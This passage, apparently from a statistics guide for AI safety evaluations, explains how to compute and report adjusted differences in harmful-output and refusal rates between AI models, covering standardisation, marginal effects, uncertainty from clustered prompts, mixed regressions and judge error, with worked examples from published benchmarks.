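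Suppose a regression includes the base-10 logarithm of parameter count with a coefficient of −1, and predicts a harmful output with probability 2% on half the rows and 30% on the other half. The values of p(1−p) are 0.0196 and 0.21, with an average of 0.115, so the average slope is −11.5 pp per unit, where one unit is a tenfold increase in parameters. But recalculating the probabilities after a tenfold increase gives an average fall of only 8.8 pp, because the curve flattens as the rates approach zero. A tenfold decrease would raise the average rate by 13.5 pp. The slope is accurate for very small changes, but readers usually want to know about large ones, so the finite change is the better figure to report.

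The size of the change should be realistic. *Behind the Curve* (Hanmer and Kalkan, 2013) criticises the habit of moving a variable from its minimum to its maximum when few cases could make that move, such as voters going from strong Democrat to strong Republican. Multiplying the parameter count of the largest AI model in a test by ten raises the same problem, because no tested model is that large.

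The word "marginal" causes much of the confusion about these methods. In economics, a marginal effect is the effect of a very small change, which is a slope. In statistics, a marginal quantity is one averaged over other variables, like the totals in the margin of a table. *Quick start*, the introduction to the marginaleffects package for R and Python, points out that these meanings are opposites, a derivative and an integral, and uses "marginal effect" only for slopes. Williams and many applied papers also use the term for a difference between two groups. The average marginal effect of B against A is marginal only in the statistical sense, because it averages over prompts and involves no small change.

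For odds ratios, "marginal" again has its statistical sense. Karlson, Popham and Holm (2021), in *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits*, distinguish conditional odds ratios, which hold other predictors fixed, from marginal ones, which they calculate by standardisation. For the invented models C and D, the conditional odds ratio was 9 and the marginal odds ratio was 5.4.

### Standardisation and causal claims

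Epidemiologists have long used the same arithmetic, called direct standardisation, to compare death or disease rates between populations with different age structures. They multiply each age group's rate by that group's share of a standard population and add up the results. The last row of the table above uses this method with prompt categories instead of age groups. Every AI model gets the same set of category weights, so differences in the mix of prompts do not affect the comparison.

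A regression extends this method to numeric variables, such as prompt length, and to combinations with few or no responses. In a medical example, *Standardisation of rates using logistic regression* uses a regression on age and sex to predict the rate of a thyroid disorder for each single year of age. For a 65-year-old man, the predicted log-odds are −4.18, or a probability of 1.5%. The paper then weights each prediction by the number of people of that age and sex in the national population.

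Regression-based standardisation is also called g-computation, and *Covariate adjustment in cluster randomised trials* treats the terms as synonyms. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually randomised trials* contrasts standardisation with direct adjustment, which takes the treatment effect from the regression coefficient and so leaves out interactions with treatment. With standardisation, the analyst first chooses which summary to report and can then make the regression as flexible as the data allow.

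The calculation always produces a number, but reading that number as a causal effect, meaning the change in harmful outputs if B had answered these prompts instead of A, requires several assumptions:

- Within each category, the prompts that A received must be comparable to those that B received. This fails if B got the worst of the severe prompts.
- Both AI models must have answered prompts of every kind over which the analyst averages. This is the overlap condition. If B had never received a mild prompt, a regression without an interaction would still predict B's mild rate, but only by assuming that the odds ratio found on severe prompts also holds for mild ones.
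- The regression must describe the rates reasonably well.
- The system prompt, the filters and the judge's error rates must be the same for both AI models. Otherwise the AI-model label stands for all of these at once.

Williams writes that because the two hypothetical populations differ only in the variable of interest, that variable must cause the difference in their predicted outcomes. This is true of the predictions, but an unrecorded difference between the actual people or prompts could be responsible for the difference in their outcomes.

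Williams also reports a more basic objection from analysts who doubt that it makes sense to treat men as though they were women in a calculation. This objection is much weaker for AI models because testers can send model A's prompts to model B and count the harmful outputs. If they have the resources, they should do this instead of relying on a regression.

### Why adjustment leaves the difference unchanged in a fully crossed design

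If every AI model answers every prompt the same number of times, adjusting for prompt variables cannot change the average difference between models. This follows from the equations that define the fitted regression.

Let yᵢ be 1 if response i shows the outcome and 0 if it does not, and let pᵢ be its predicted probability. Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, chooses the coefficients that maximise

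Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

The slope of this sum with respect to the coefficient of predictor j is Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢⱼ. At the maximum all these slopes are zero, which gives the score equations:

Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢⱼ = 0 for every predictor j

The AI-model term for B equals 1 on B's rows and 0 on all others, so only B's rows remain in its score equation, and their predictions must add up to B's actual number of harmful outputs. The average prediction over B's rows therefore equals B's raw rate. The intercept equals 1 on every row, so the predictions for all rows must add up to the total number of harmful outputs. Subtracting B's totals shows that the average prediction over A's rows equals A's raw rate.

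In step 2, B's copy of the dataset contains every AI model's prompts, relabelled as B's. In a fully crossed design, every AI model receives the same prompts in the same proportions, so the copy is B's own rows repeated once for each AI model. The average prediction over the copy therefore equals the average over B's own rows, which is B's raw rate. The same is true of A, so the adjusted difference equals the raw difference.

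This holds for any set of prompt variables, even if the regression fits badly. The coefficient, however, can change depending on which prompt variables are included. In *RefusalBench*, adjustment for task type and risk tier raised the odds ratio, but the difference in average refusal rates between Anthropic's AI models and the others is about 61 percentage points with or without adjustment. In *Lumen-bench*, adjustment doubled the odds ratio for the system prompt, but the difference for the 27 AI models in the regression stayed at 12.1 percentage points.

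The proof covers only variables that belong to the prompt. Response length, for example, differs between AI models even when the prompts are identical, so adjusting for it can change the difference. Dropping refusals or blocked responses also invalidates the result, because the AI models' remaining rows no longer match.

It also depends on ordinary maximum likelihood. If an AI model never produces the outcome, its coefficient is infinite, and analysts may use Firth's method, which penalises extreme estimates. *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* (2026) shows that the method is equivalent to adding two artificial copies of each response, one scored 1 and the other 0, with small weights. This moves average predictions from the observed rate towards 50%. In the interaction regression for A and B, it adds half a harmful and half a harmless output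 to each cell. B's rate on mild prompts rises from 1% to 1.24%, and the average difference shrinks slightly, to −5.4 pp. The distortion matters more when outcomes are very rare. An AI model with no harmful outputs on 200 prompts in a category would get a predicted rate of 0.25%, which is 25 times too high if its true rate is 1 in 10,000.

Many evaluations assign each prompt to an AI model at random instead of giving every prompt to every model. The models then receive similar mixes of prompts, and the mixes become more alike as the sample grows. For medical trials, Bornkamp (2022) presents a corresponding result from Rosenblum and van der Laan that standardising a logistic regression gives an unbiased estimate of the overall effect in large samples, even when the regression is wrong. This result depends on random assignment, so it does not apply to logs of real traffic or to red-teaming competitions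 in which participants choose their targets.

### An average over prompts or a prediction for the average prompt?

Instead of averaging predictions, some software can average the predictors and make a single prediction for this average case. This shortcut gives the same answer after a linear regression but not after a logistic regression, as Buis (2007) points out in *predict and adjust with logistic regression*.

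Halvorson, in *marginal standardization*, explains the difference with an example from a 2014 paper by Muller and MacLehose. An event happens to 99% of men and 50% of women in a group with equal numbers of each, so the overall rate is 74.5%. Setting the variable for sex to its mean of 0.5 gives log-odds of 2.30, midway between 4.60 for men and 0 for women. This corresponds to a probability of 90.9%, which is not the rate for men, for women or for the whole group.

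In the invented example, the same shortcut requires a prompt that is half severe. It gives rates of 8.6% for A and 4.8% for B, roughly half the correct averages, and a difference of −3.8 pp instead of −5.5 pp.

The effect calculated for an average case can understate or overstate the average effect over the observed cases. Williams used survey data on diabetes among 10,335 Americans and found that the adjusted difference between Black and other respondents was 2.9 pp for the average case and 4.0 pp as an average over the observed cases. Hanmer and Kalkan studied votes for George W. Bush or John Kerry in 2004. Their average case was a 48-year-old white woman with moderate politics, a combination of characteristics that no respondent had. Changing her view of the economy from "the same" to "somewhat worse" lowered her probability of voting for Bush by 17 pp, but the average change over the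 actual respondents was 4 pp.

The shape of the logistic curve explains both results (Hanmer and Kalkan used a probit regression, whose curve is very similar). In the election data, the average voter had a 60% chance of voting for Bush, close to the steepest part of the curve, but many real voters strongly favored one candidate, so their probabilities changed less. In the diabetes data, the average case had a risk of about 3%, on the flat part of the curve, and older people with higher risks contributed most of the average effect. Harmful outputs are usually rare, so safety evaluations are more like the diabetes data than the election data, and predicting for an average prompt will tend to understate differences between AI models.

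Sometimes the choice makes almost no difference. University of Virginia Library's *A Beginner’s Guide to Marginal Effects* reanalysed Williams's data and found a difference of 8.78 pp at age 70 when averaging over the actual men and women, and 8.75 pp for a person who was 52.5% female. Sex had little effect on diabetes in this regression, so how the analyst handled it hardly mattered. Prompt category, by contrast, often has a very large effect on refusals and harmful outputs.

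Hanmer and Kalkan's main argument for averaging over observed cases is that researchers collect samples to learn about populations, and nobody has a theory about the average case. Among articles with regressions of this kind in three leading political science journals in 2006, 68% reported effects for an average case and only 1% averaged over observed cases.

They also compare their predictions with the official election result. The average prediction over their respondents was a 51% share for Bush, which matched that result, while the prediction for the average case was 60%. The match mainly shows that the survey sample was representative, because the score equations force a logistic regression's average prediction to equal the share in the sample, and this holds approximately for a probit regression too. But the 60% figure does show how far the prediction for an average case can be from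 the share in the group it is supposed to represent.

An analyst may have a reason to calculate predictions at particular values. Williams calculated the difference in diabetes risk at several ages and found 0.6 pp at age 20 and 8.8 pp at age 70. Similarly, a developer whose product receives only severe prompts would want the 10 pp gap between A and B on those prompts rather than the average of 5.5 pp.

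### Would a linear regression do as well?

A linear regression of the yes/no outcome on the same predictors, often called a linear probability model, gives coefficients in percentage points directly, without the conversion that a regression in log-odds requires. Gomila (*Logistic or linear*, 2021) argues that linear regression is generally the best way to estimate the effect of an experimental treatment on a yes/no outcome, and supports this with a proof, simulations and data on 24,191 students in 56 middle schools.

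Gomila's argument for linear regression is persuasive when the evaluation is fully crossed. Linear regression has its own version of the score equations, so the AI-model coefficient exactly equals the raw difference. It can also include AI models that never produce the outcome, three of which Bonás and colleagues had to leave out of their logistic regression.

The case for linear regression is weaker when the AI models received different prompts. In the invented example, a linear regression without an interaction gives the correct average difference of −5.5 pp, but it also predicts a harmful-output rate of −2.6% for B on mild prompts. The average is correct only because B's mix of mild and severe prompts is the reverse of A's. If B had instead received 500 mild and 500 severe prompts, with the same rate in each category, 65% of the pooled prompts would be mild and the correct average difference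 would be −4.15 pp. The linear regression would give −3.85 pp because it weights each category by n_A × n_B/(n_A + n_B), where n_A and n_B are the numbers of responses from A and B in that category, rather than by the category's share of the prompts. A logistic regression without an interaction would give −4.17 pp.

The logistic regression does better here because the odds ratio between A and B is similar in both categories, while the gap in percentage points differs. If the gap in percentage points were constant, the linear regression would do better. With an interaction between model and category, both regressions reproduce the observed rates and give −4.15 pp, so including the interaction matters more than choosing between linear and logistic regression. But a large evaluation may have too few responses to estimate every interaction, in which case the choice of regression affects the result.

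Horrace and Oaxaca showed, according to Khoudary's notes on Gomila's paper, that the bias of a linear regression grows with the share of its predictions that fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Negative predictions are likely when harmful-output rates are close to zero. Speed is a weaker argument for linear regression than it used to be. Allison considers the difference hardly noticeable for a single logistic regression even with a million observations, although it can still matter when an analyst refits the regression thousands of times.

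### Software and a published example

The `marginaleffects` package carries out all five steps. If `d` is a dataset with one row per response, the R code for the invented example is:

```r
library(marginaleffects)
fit <- glm(harmful ~ ai_model * category, data = d, family = binomial)
avg_predictions(fit, variables = "ai_model", by = "ai_model", type = "response")
avg_comparisons(fit, variables = "ai_model", type = "response")
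```

The asterisk in the second line adds the interaction. The third line returns the average adjusted predictions, 0.160 and 0.105, and the fourth returns the average marginal effect, −0.055. The Python version is very similar. Stata's `margins` command performs the same calculation, but the *margins* manual calls the averages predictive margins or potential-outcome means.

Two arguments in the third line are easy to leave out, and the output looks plausible without them. The `variables` argument makes the package build the relabelled copies, which marginaleffects' *Predictions* chapter calls a counterfactual grid. Without it, the function averages each AI model's predictions over that model's own prompts, which by the score equations gives the raw rates of 7.6% and 16.2%. The `type` argument sets the scale of the predictions. In the version that Arel-Bundock and colleagues described in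 2024, `avg_predictions` without this argument averaged the log-odds and converted the result back to a probability. In the invented example, this gives 8.6% and 4.8%, the same figures as for the imaginary half-severe prompt.

Average marginal effects already appear in research on AI models, such as *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026). The study turned 5,376 debates from Debate.org into conversations between a user and an AI model. Other AI models judged whether the tested model ended up endorsing the user's argument. The study used a logistic regression that adjusted for, among other things, the user's apparent expertise, rhetorical style and stance, and the initial distance between the user's stance and the tested model's. After adjustment, the tested models endorsed left-leaning users' arguments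 7.6 pp more often than right-leaning users' (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 9.2 pp).

People on Debate.org chose their own topics and arguments, so unrecorded differences between left-leaning and right-leaning users could explain part of this gap. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore repeated the study with simulated users. The adjusted gap was 36.5 pp when each simulated user defended whatever position suited its politics, and 13.6 pp when left-leaning and right-leaning users defended the same positions. The smaller figure is better evidence about how the AI models respond to a user's politics, because politics and position mostly went together in the first version, which left the regression with little information to separate their effects.

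Because these results are in percentage points, readers can also compare them between separate regressions, which is risky with log-odds coefficients. Elbouanani and colleagues trained one copy of the AI model Qwen3-8B on political articles from Wikipedia and another on articles about the same subjects from Grokipedia, a more right-leaning online encyclopedia. The adjusted gap in favour of left-leaning users was 13.1 percentage points after training on Wikipedia and −1.2 after training on Grokipedia.

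## How uncertain is an adjusted difference between AI models?

The adjusted difference of −5.5 pp between models A and B comes from 2,000 responses, and another 2,000 would give a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies between such samples, and for A and B we can calculate it from the counts alone. When n independent responses have a harmful-output rate of p, the variance of that rate is p(1−p)/n.

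| | Rate | Responses | Variance of the rate (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, mild | 2% | 800 | 24.5 |
| B, mild | 1% | 200 | 49.5 |
| A, severe | 30% | 200 | 1,050 |
| B, severe | 20% | 800 | 200 |
| Sum | | 2,000 | 1,324 |

Half the pooled prompts are mild and half severe, so each rate enters the adjusted difference with a weight of ½ and each variance with a weight of ¼. The variances sum to 1,324 millionths, so the adjusted difference has a variance of 331 millionths and a standard error of 0.018, or 1.8 pp. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −9.1 to −1.9 pp.

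A's 200 severe prompts account for 79% of the variance. Adjustment removes the bias from the uneven mix of prompts but doesn't restore the lost precision. If each model had received 500 mild and 500 severe prompts, the standard error would have been 1.4 pp.

### The delta method, the bootstrap and posterior simulation

Regression software estimates the uncertainty of coefficients in log-odds, so it needs a further step to reach percentage points. The delta method multiplies each coefficient's standard error by the slope of the prediction. For A on severe prompts, the log-odds have a variance of 1/60 + 1/140 = 0.0238 and a standard error of 0.154. The slope p(1−p) is 0.21, and 0.154 × 0.21 gives 3.2 pp, which agrees with the table. For several coefficients at once the formula is

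variance of the difference ≈ gᵀVg

where g lists the slopes of the average difference with respect to each coefficient and V holds the coefficients' variances and covariances. The method treats the logistic curve as a straight line over the range of the error, which works poorly near zero. For B on mild prompts it gives an interval from −0.4% to 2.4%, and a rate cannot be negative.

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data instead of using the formula. The analyst draws rows at random, with replacement, until the new dataset is as large as the original, then refits the regression and recalculates the difference. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. For A and B, the standard error is again 1.8 pp.

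Posterior simulation starts from a Bayesian regression, which combines the data with a prior distribution describing which values were plausible beforehand. This produces many plausible sets of coefficients, called draws. The analyst calculates the average difference for each draw and takes the middle 95% of these differences. With a flat prior on each of the four rates, the differences centre on −5.4 pp with a standard deviation of 1.8 pp.

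The choice between these methods rarely matters with this much data. It matters much more whether the responses are independent, as all these calculations assume.

### Repeated answers and shared prompts

Suppose A's 200 severe responses came from only 40 prompts, each answered five times. A prompt that gets a harmful answer once will probably get another, so five answers contain less information than answers to five different prompts. If ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt and m is the number of answers per prompt, the variance grows by a factor of

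1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3. The standard error of the adjusted difference rises from 1.8 to 2.9 pp, and the interval becomes −11.2 to 0.2 pp. The number of responses is the same, but the interval now includes zero, so the data are compatible with B being no safer than the other model.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener and colleagues) asked each prompt five times. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 112 trials changed from an answer to a refusal and one changed the other way. By majority vote over the five trials, 23 prompts changed, all towards refusal. McNemar's test, which compares the two directions of change, gives a statistic of 107 for the trials and would give 21 for the prompts. Both are far above the 3.8 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the increase in refusals is significant either way, but a smaller change could easily be significant when counted by trials and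 not when counted by prompts.

Sharing prompts between AI models has the opposite effect on a comparison. A guide from tidyverse, a collection of packages for the R language, gives the formula:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

When the same prompts are difficult for two AI models, the covariance between their estimated rates is positive, and the difference is more precise than it would be if the rates were independent. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each refused 75.0% of the time in *RefusalBench* and disagreed on only six of 703 matched trials. The standard error of their difference is 2.3 pp if the matching is ignored, but about 0.35 pp in a paired analysis. For simplicity, both figures treat the trials as independent of one another. According to the guide, ignoring correlation within prompts makes real differences harder to detect. This is true of correlation between the two models' answers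 to the same prompt, but ignoring correlation among one model's repeated answers to a prompt makes chance differences look real.

In a fully crossed design, one calculation deals with both problems. For each prompt, average each AI model's answers and subtract one average from the other. Then

standard error = standard deviation of the prompt-level differences / √(number of prompts)

For a regression, the equivalent is a cluster-robust standard error, which is calculated by adding up the errors within each prompt before squaring the totals. Setting `vcov = ~prompt_id` in `avg_comparisons`, from the `marginaleffects` package, gives this standard error.

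A bootstrap also has to account for variation between scenarios. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on tests of AI models that operate computers, warns that resampling single runs "dramatically" understates uncertainty because it misses this variation. One solution is to resample whole tasks. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) does this 5,000 times and keeps every AI model's matched results for each task it draws, which also preserves the pairing between models.

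A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the answers within each selected group. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes this version as more conservative. It is often too conservative, because the average for each prompt already contains the noise in its answers, and resampling the answers adds that noise again. It also doesn't correct for having too few groups. *GraSP* (2026), a study of AI agents, draws three runs with replacement from the three available, then draws tasks within each run. With only three runs, a bootstrap captures on average about two-thirds of the variance between runs.

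### These prompts or similar ones?

Clustering by prompt assumes that the prompts are a sample from a larger set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. Evaluators often confuse the two. The same distinction applies to refusals and harmful outputs.

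With J prompts and m answers to each, the variance of an AI model's average rate over similar prompts is

(variance between prompts)/J + (average variance within a prompt)/(J × m)

For the fixed benchmark, only the second term remains. If an AI model always refuses 50 of 100 prompts and never refuses the other 50, its refusal rate on the benchmark is exactly 50%, because asking again would not change the result. As an estimate of the refusal rate on similar prompts, this figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which only new prompts can reduce.

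Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. On one of them, GPQA-Diamond, the usual standard error (the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of their number) was valid for generalized accuracy, which covers similar questions, but too large for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the benchmark. According to NIST, some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Both results are valid, and the choice between them depends on the claim being made. A company that must pass a fixed acceptance test needs the narrower interval for benchmark accuracy, but a claim that one model is safer than another nearly always needs the wider one because it extends beyond the test prompts.

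Tasks with similar average scores can differ in how much variation comes from repeated answers to the same question and how much comes from differences between questions. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one about reading tables and one about logical fallacies. Their answers to the same question were more consistent on the tables task, but the questions in that task differed more from each other. More repeats would help most on the fallacies task, while more questions would help most on the tables task.

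### A claim about a group of AI models

An evaluator may also want to generalise over AI models. In *RefusalBench*, the odds ratio for refusal by Anthropic's models is 21.03, with a 95% interval of 14.58–30.34 when clustering by prompt. When Weidener and colleagues clustered by AI model instead, the estimate stayed the same but the interval widened to 5.70–77.55. On the log-odds scale, the standard error is 3.6 times as large.

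The reason is that each AI model has only one provider. The 12,684 responses come from 18 AI models, four of them from Anthropic, and adding prompts gives no information about how another Anthropic model would behave. Weidener and colleagues also estimated the variance in log-odds as 2.70 between AI models and 0.85 between prompts, and they think the wider interval represents the uncertainty more faithfully. The narrower interval is adequate for a claim about these 18 models, but even the wider one may be too narrow for a claim about Anthropic as a provider. Methods of this kind tend to understate uncertainty when there are few clusters, and Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved so similarly that they hardly count as two separate pieces of evidence.

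The same problem affects differences in percentage points. If we treat each AI model's overall refusal rate as a single observation, the gap of 61 pp between Anthropic's models and the others has an interval of about 42 to 79 pp. The other providers' rates range from 0.1% to 94.6%, and leaving out only the highest, Kimi K2.6, would raise the gap to 67 pp. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* drops one AI model at a time as a similar check. This helps find an influential model, but it does not produce an interval for untested models.

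### Typical prompts and average rates

A mixed regression represents differences between prompts directly. It adds a random effect, a separate shift in log-odds for each prompt:

logit(p) = intercept + AI-model term + category terms + uⱼ

The shifts uⱼ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, which the regression estimates. Estimates for prompts with few answers also use data from the other prompts, which moves them towards the average. Keller and colleagues found that mixed regressions gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simpler methods, with narrower intervals, but required more assumptions.

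The coefficients of a mixed regression describe a typical prompt, one for which uⱼ is 0, and converting its log-odds to a probability does not give the average rate across prompts. If a typical prompt has log-odds of −3 and σ is 2, its harmful-output rate is 4.7%. A prompt one standard deviation more dangerous has log-odds of −1 and a rate of 27%, while a prompt one standard deviation less dangerous has a rate of 0.7%. The more dangerous prompt raises the average far more than the less dangerous one lowers it, and the average rate over the whole distribution is about 13%. A common shortcut, dividing the log-odds by √(1 + 0.346σ²) before converting, gives 12.5%.

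This mistake can be hard to notice in published results because software often labels the typical-prompt figure an "estimated marginal mean". In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) gave four AI models 726 adversarial prompts, half of them with images, and seventeen people rated the responses for harm. Van Doren and Ford fitted a mixed regression with random effects for participants and prompts; the prompt effects had a standard deviation of 1.92. To calculate the estimated marginal means, they set the random effects to zero, averaged the log-odds over the prompt conditions, and converted the result to a probability.

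| AI model | Observed rate of successful attacks | Estimated marginal mean |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 11% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 6.7% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | 30.9% |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 71.5% |

All four figures in the last column are further from 50% than the observed rates. The gap between Pixtral 12B and GPT-4o grows from 43 to 65 percentage points, even though every AI model received every prompt, so there was no imbalance to adjust for. Averaging properly, over both random effects, removes most of the discrepancy. For GPT-4o, it gives 8% for prompts with images and 29% for text-only prompts, close to the observed 8% and 30%.

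The study's standard errors also look too small. The 2,904 responses received 47,408 ratings, about 16 each. Random effects for prompts and participants do not account for which ratings share a response. If GPT-4o gives a harmful answer by chance, the regression treats each rating of that answer as separate evidence about GPT-4o.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), a follow-up study, added four newer AI models. It reports its main estimates of harmfulness in log-odds, which can't be mistaken for rates, but it doesn't give adjusted rates as well. For outright refusals of prompts with images, it averages the eight models' log-odds and then converts the average to a rate, which gives 2.2%. Converting each model's log-odds to a rate before averaging gives 14%. The fitting procedure did not fully converge, so neither figure is strong evidence about the models.

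Of the three papers, *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) presents its results most carefully. It compares attacks in English and Mexican Spanish using Bayesian mixed regressions, and reports the comparisons as odds ratios, with the observed rates given separately. Attacks succeeded 41.2% of the time against Pixtral Large and 11.3% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those rates imply an odds ratio of 5.5, whereas the regression's is 11.6. Noncollapsibility would produce a gap in this direction, since the prompts' random effects have a standard deviation of 1.74.

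To estimate an adjusted rate for prompts similar to those tested, an analyst can draw many values of the prompt effect uⱼ from the fitted distribution, convert each prediction to a probability and average the probabilities. For a fixed set of prompts, the analyst uses each prompt's estimated effect instead of random draws. In a fully crossed evaluation, the raw rates are sufficient, and the analyst needs the mixed regression only to estimate the uncertainty.

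### *HiBayES* and its follow-up

The UK AI Security Institute has built software for regressions of this kind. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes Bayesian regressions for nested evaluation data, in which repeated answers belong to questions, questions to subdomains and subdomains to domains. The regressions share information across these levels, and their intervals are calculated from the posterior draws.

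In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated accuracy was 47% for coding (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). A plain average over all the answers is about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical regression puts overall performance midway between the two domains, which amounts to a decision to weight them equally. Luettgau and colleagues present this as an advantage of the regression, but an analyst could make the same decision by averaging the two percentages.

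The approach is more useful when data are scarce or unusual. On GAIA, a test of AI agents with 165 tasks, most tasks had a success rate of either 0% or 100% over repeated attempts. An ordinary binomial regression predicts more rates in between, so Luettgau and colleagues used a beta-binomial regression, which lets each task have its own success rate.

Their rule for comparing AI models is less convincing. They treat two models as different if their intervals do not overlap, and as equivalent if one interval lies inside the other. Suppose two independent refusal rates are 30% and 22%, each with a standard error of 2.5 pp. Their intervals, 25.1% to 34.9% and 17.1% to 26.9%, overlap, but the interval for the difference is 1.1 to 14.9 pp, which excludes zero. The rule for equivalence is worse, because a model tested on only ten prompts may have an interval so wide that the model would count as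 equivalent to almost any other. It would be better to calculate the difference for every posterior draw. A claim of equivalence would then require the interval for the difference to lie within a margin chosen in advance.

A 2026 follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares simple intervals, a bootstrap of single items, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian regressions. Methods that ignored the nesting gave biased estimates and could suggest differences between AI models that were not real. On the agent benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap. This stability is useful when each run is expensive, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because priors and shared information can keep estimates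 steady when data are few even if the estimates are wrong.

### When a rate is 0% or 100%

Strong safety training often produces groups of responses with no harmful outputs or only refusals, which statisticians call perfect separation. If B had produced no harmful outputs on its 200 mild prompts, its log-odds there would be minus infinity, and the software would either stop at a large negative number or report an error. The predicted rate would still be 0%, and the adjusted difference would be −6.0 pp.

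In *RefusalBench*, Anthropic's models refused all 60 benign requests about making proteins more stable and 10.1% of requests about structure prediction. Weidener and colleagues could not estimate an odds ratio between the two, but the difference in refusal rates is 89.9 percentage points.

The standard error of such a difference is harder to obtain. The delta method multiplies an enormous standard error by a slope close to zero, and the product can be unreliable or effectively zero. If all 60 responses are refusals, the formula p(1−p)/n gives exactly zero, even though 60 refusals don't prove that the AI models would always refuse. An ordinary bootstrap also gives zero, because every resample contains only refusals.

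Weidener and colleagues report Wilson intervals for individual rates, which remain reasonable even when a rate is at or near 0% or 100%. For 60 refusals out of 60, the interval is 94% to 100%. Combining it with the interval for structure prediction, 5.6% to 17.6%, gives a range of roughly 80 to 94 pp for the difference. But the 60 responses came from only three prompts, which four AI models each answered five times. If we count prompts instead, three refusals out of three give a Wilson interval of 44% to 100%. This calculation is very rough, but it suggests that we can learn little about similar requests from three prompts.

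Firth's penalty and Bayesian priors both keep the coefficients finite, but they somewhat distort the predicted rates. *Same Model, Different Weakness*, for example, uses a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2 for each coefficient, which treats effects beyond about 4 in log-odds as unlikely before seeing the data. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* proposes a similar remedy for the bootstrap. It adds an artificial individual to the data, and some of the resamples then include that individual.

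With only 200 prompts, none of these methods can distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. If none of the 200 responses is harmful, a flat prior gives an estimate of 0.5% and a 95% upper limit of about 1.5%. The upper limit is informative, but the estimate depends heavily on the prior. An analyst should therefore try several priors and report how much the difference between models changes.

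### Errors made by the judge

All these intervals assume that the judge scored the responses correctly. If the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates are the same for both AI models, then

observed difference = (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × true difference

A judge that catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones shrinks every difference by 15%. The observed difference of −5.5 pp between A and B would then correspond to a true difference of −6.5 pp, and the interval would widen to −10.7 to −2.3 pp.

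Unequal judge errors can reverse the direction of a real difference. Suppose the true adjusted rates are 16% for A and 10.5% for B, and the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs from both but wrongly flags 2% of A's harmless outputs and 8% of B's. The observed rates would be 16.1% and 16.6%, so B would appear slightly worse. Adding prompts would narrow the interval but not remove this bias. When harmful outputs are rare, false positives cause most of the bias because nearly all responses are harmless.

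An evaluator can correct for this by having people check a random sample of responses from each AI model, and then calculating

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The correction also adds uncertainty. If the 8% for B were estimated from 200 harmless responses, its standard error would be 1.9 percentage points, slightly more than the sampling error of the whole comparison. A bootstrap can account for both sources of uncertainty by resampling the checked responses along with the prompts.

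Agreement between judges is only indirect evidence that they are right. In *RefusalBench*, all three judges chose different labels for 257 of 12,684 responses, but in 256 of these the doubt was mostly about the type of refusal, not whether the AI model had refused. Random disagreement therefore seems to be a minor concern, but judges can also share a mistake. Weidener and colleagues also compared the panel with a simple search for refusal phrases on 150 responses. The two methods disagreed on four, and each time the search had missed a cautiously worded refusal. Such a search would undercount refusals most for the AI models that word them most cautiously.

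## Which variables should be adjusted for, and can model scale be one of them?

Average adjusted predictions account for differences between AI models only in the covariates, the variables that the analyst includes in the regression. A covariate is worth including if it differs between the AI models or groups compared, affects the outcome, and is set before the AI model responds. The first two conditions define a confounder. Prompt category and the language of the request can meet all three.

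In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) adjusted for whether prompts were benign or toxic when they compared how often AI models refuse prompts about different demographic groups. AI models refuse toxic prompts more often, and some groups appear more often in the toxic part of the benchmark, so a group's raw refusal rate partly reflects how the benchmark was put together. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore standardised each group's refusal rate to the mix of benign and toxic prompts in the whole benchmark, which changed some groups' rates by up to 1.2 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.2 for Teuken, a European AI model.

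### Variables that the AI model produces

Response length often differs between AI models and is often associated with harm, but it fails the third condition because the AI model determines it. Suppose the hypothetical models A and B answer the same 800 severe prompts, with harmful-output rates of 30% and 20% as before, and an analyst groups the responses by length.

| | Short responses | Long responses | All responses |
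|---|---|---|---|
| AI model A | 15 of 300 (5%) | 225 of 500 (45%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| AI model B | 25 of 500 (5%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |

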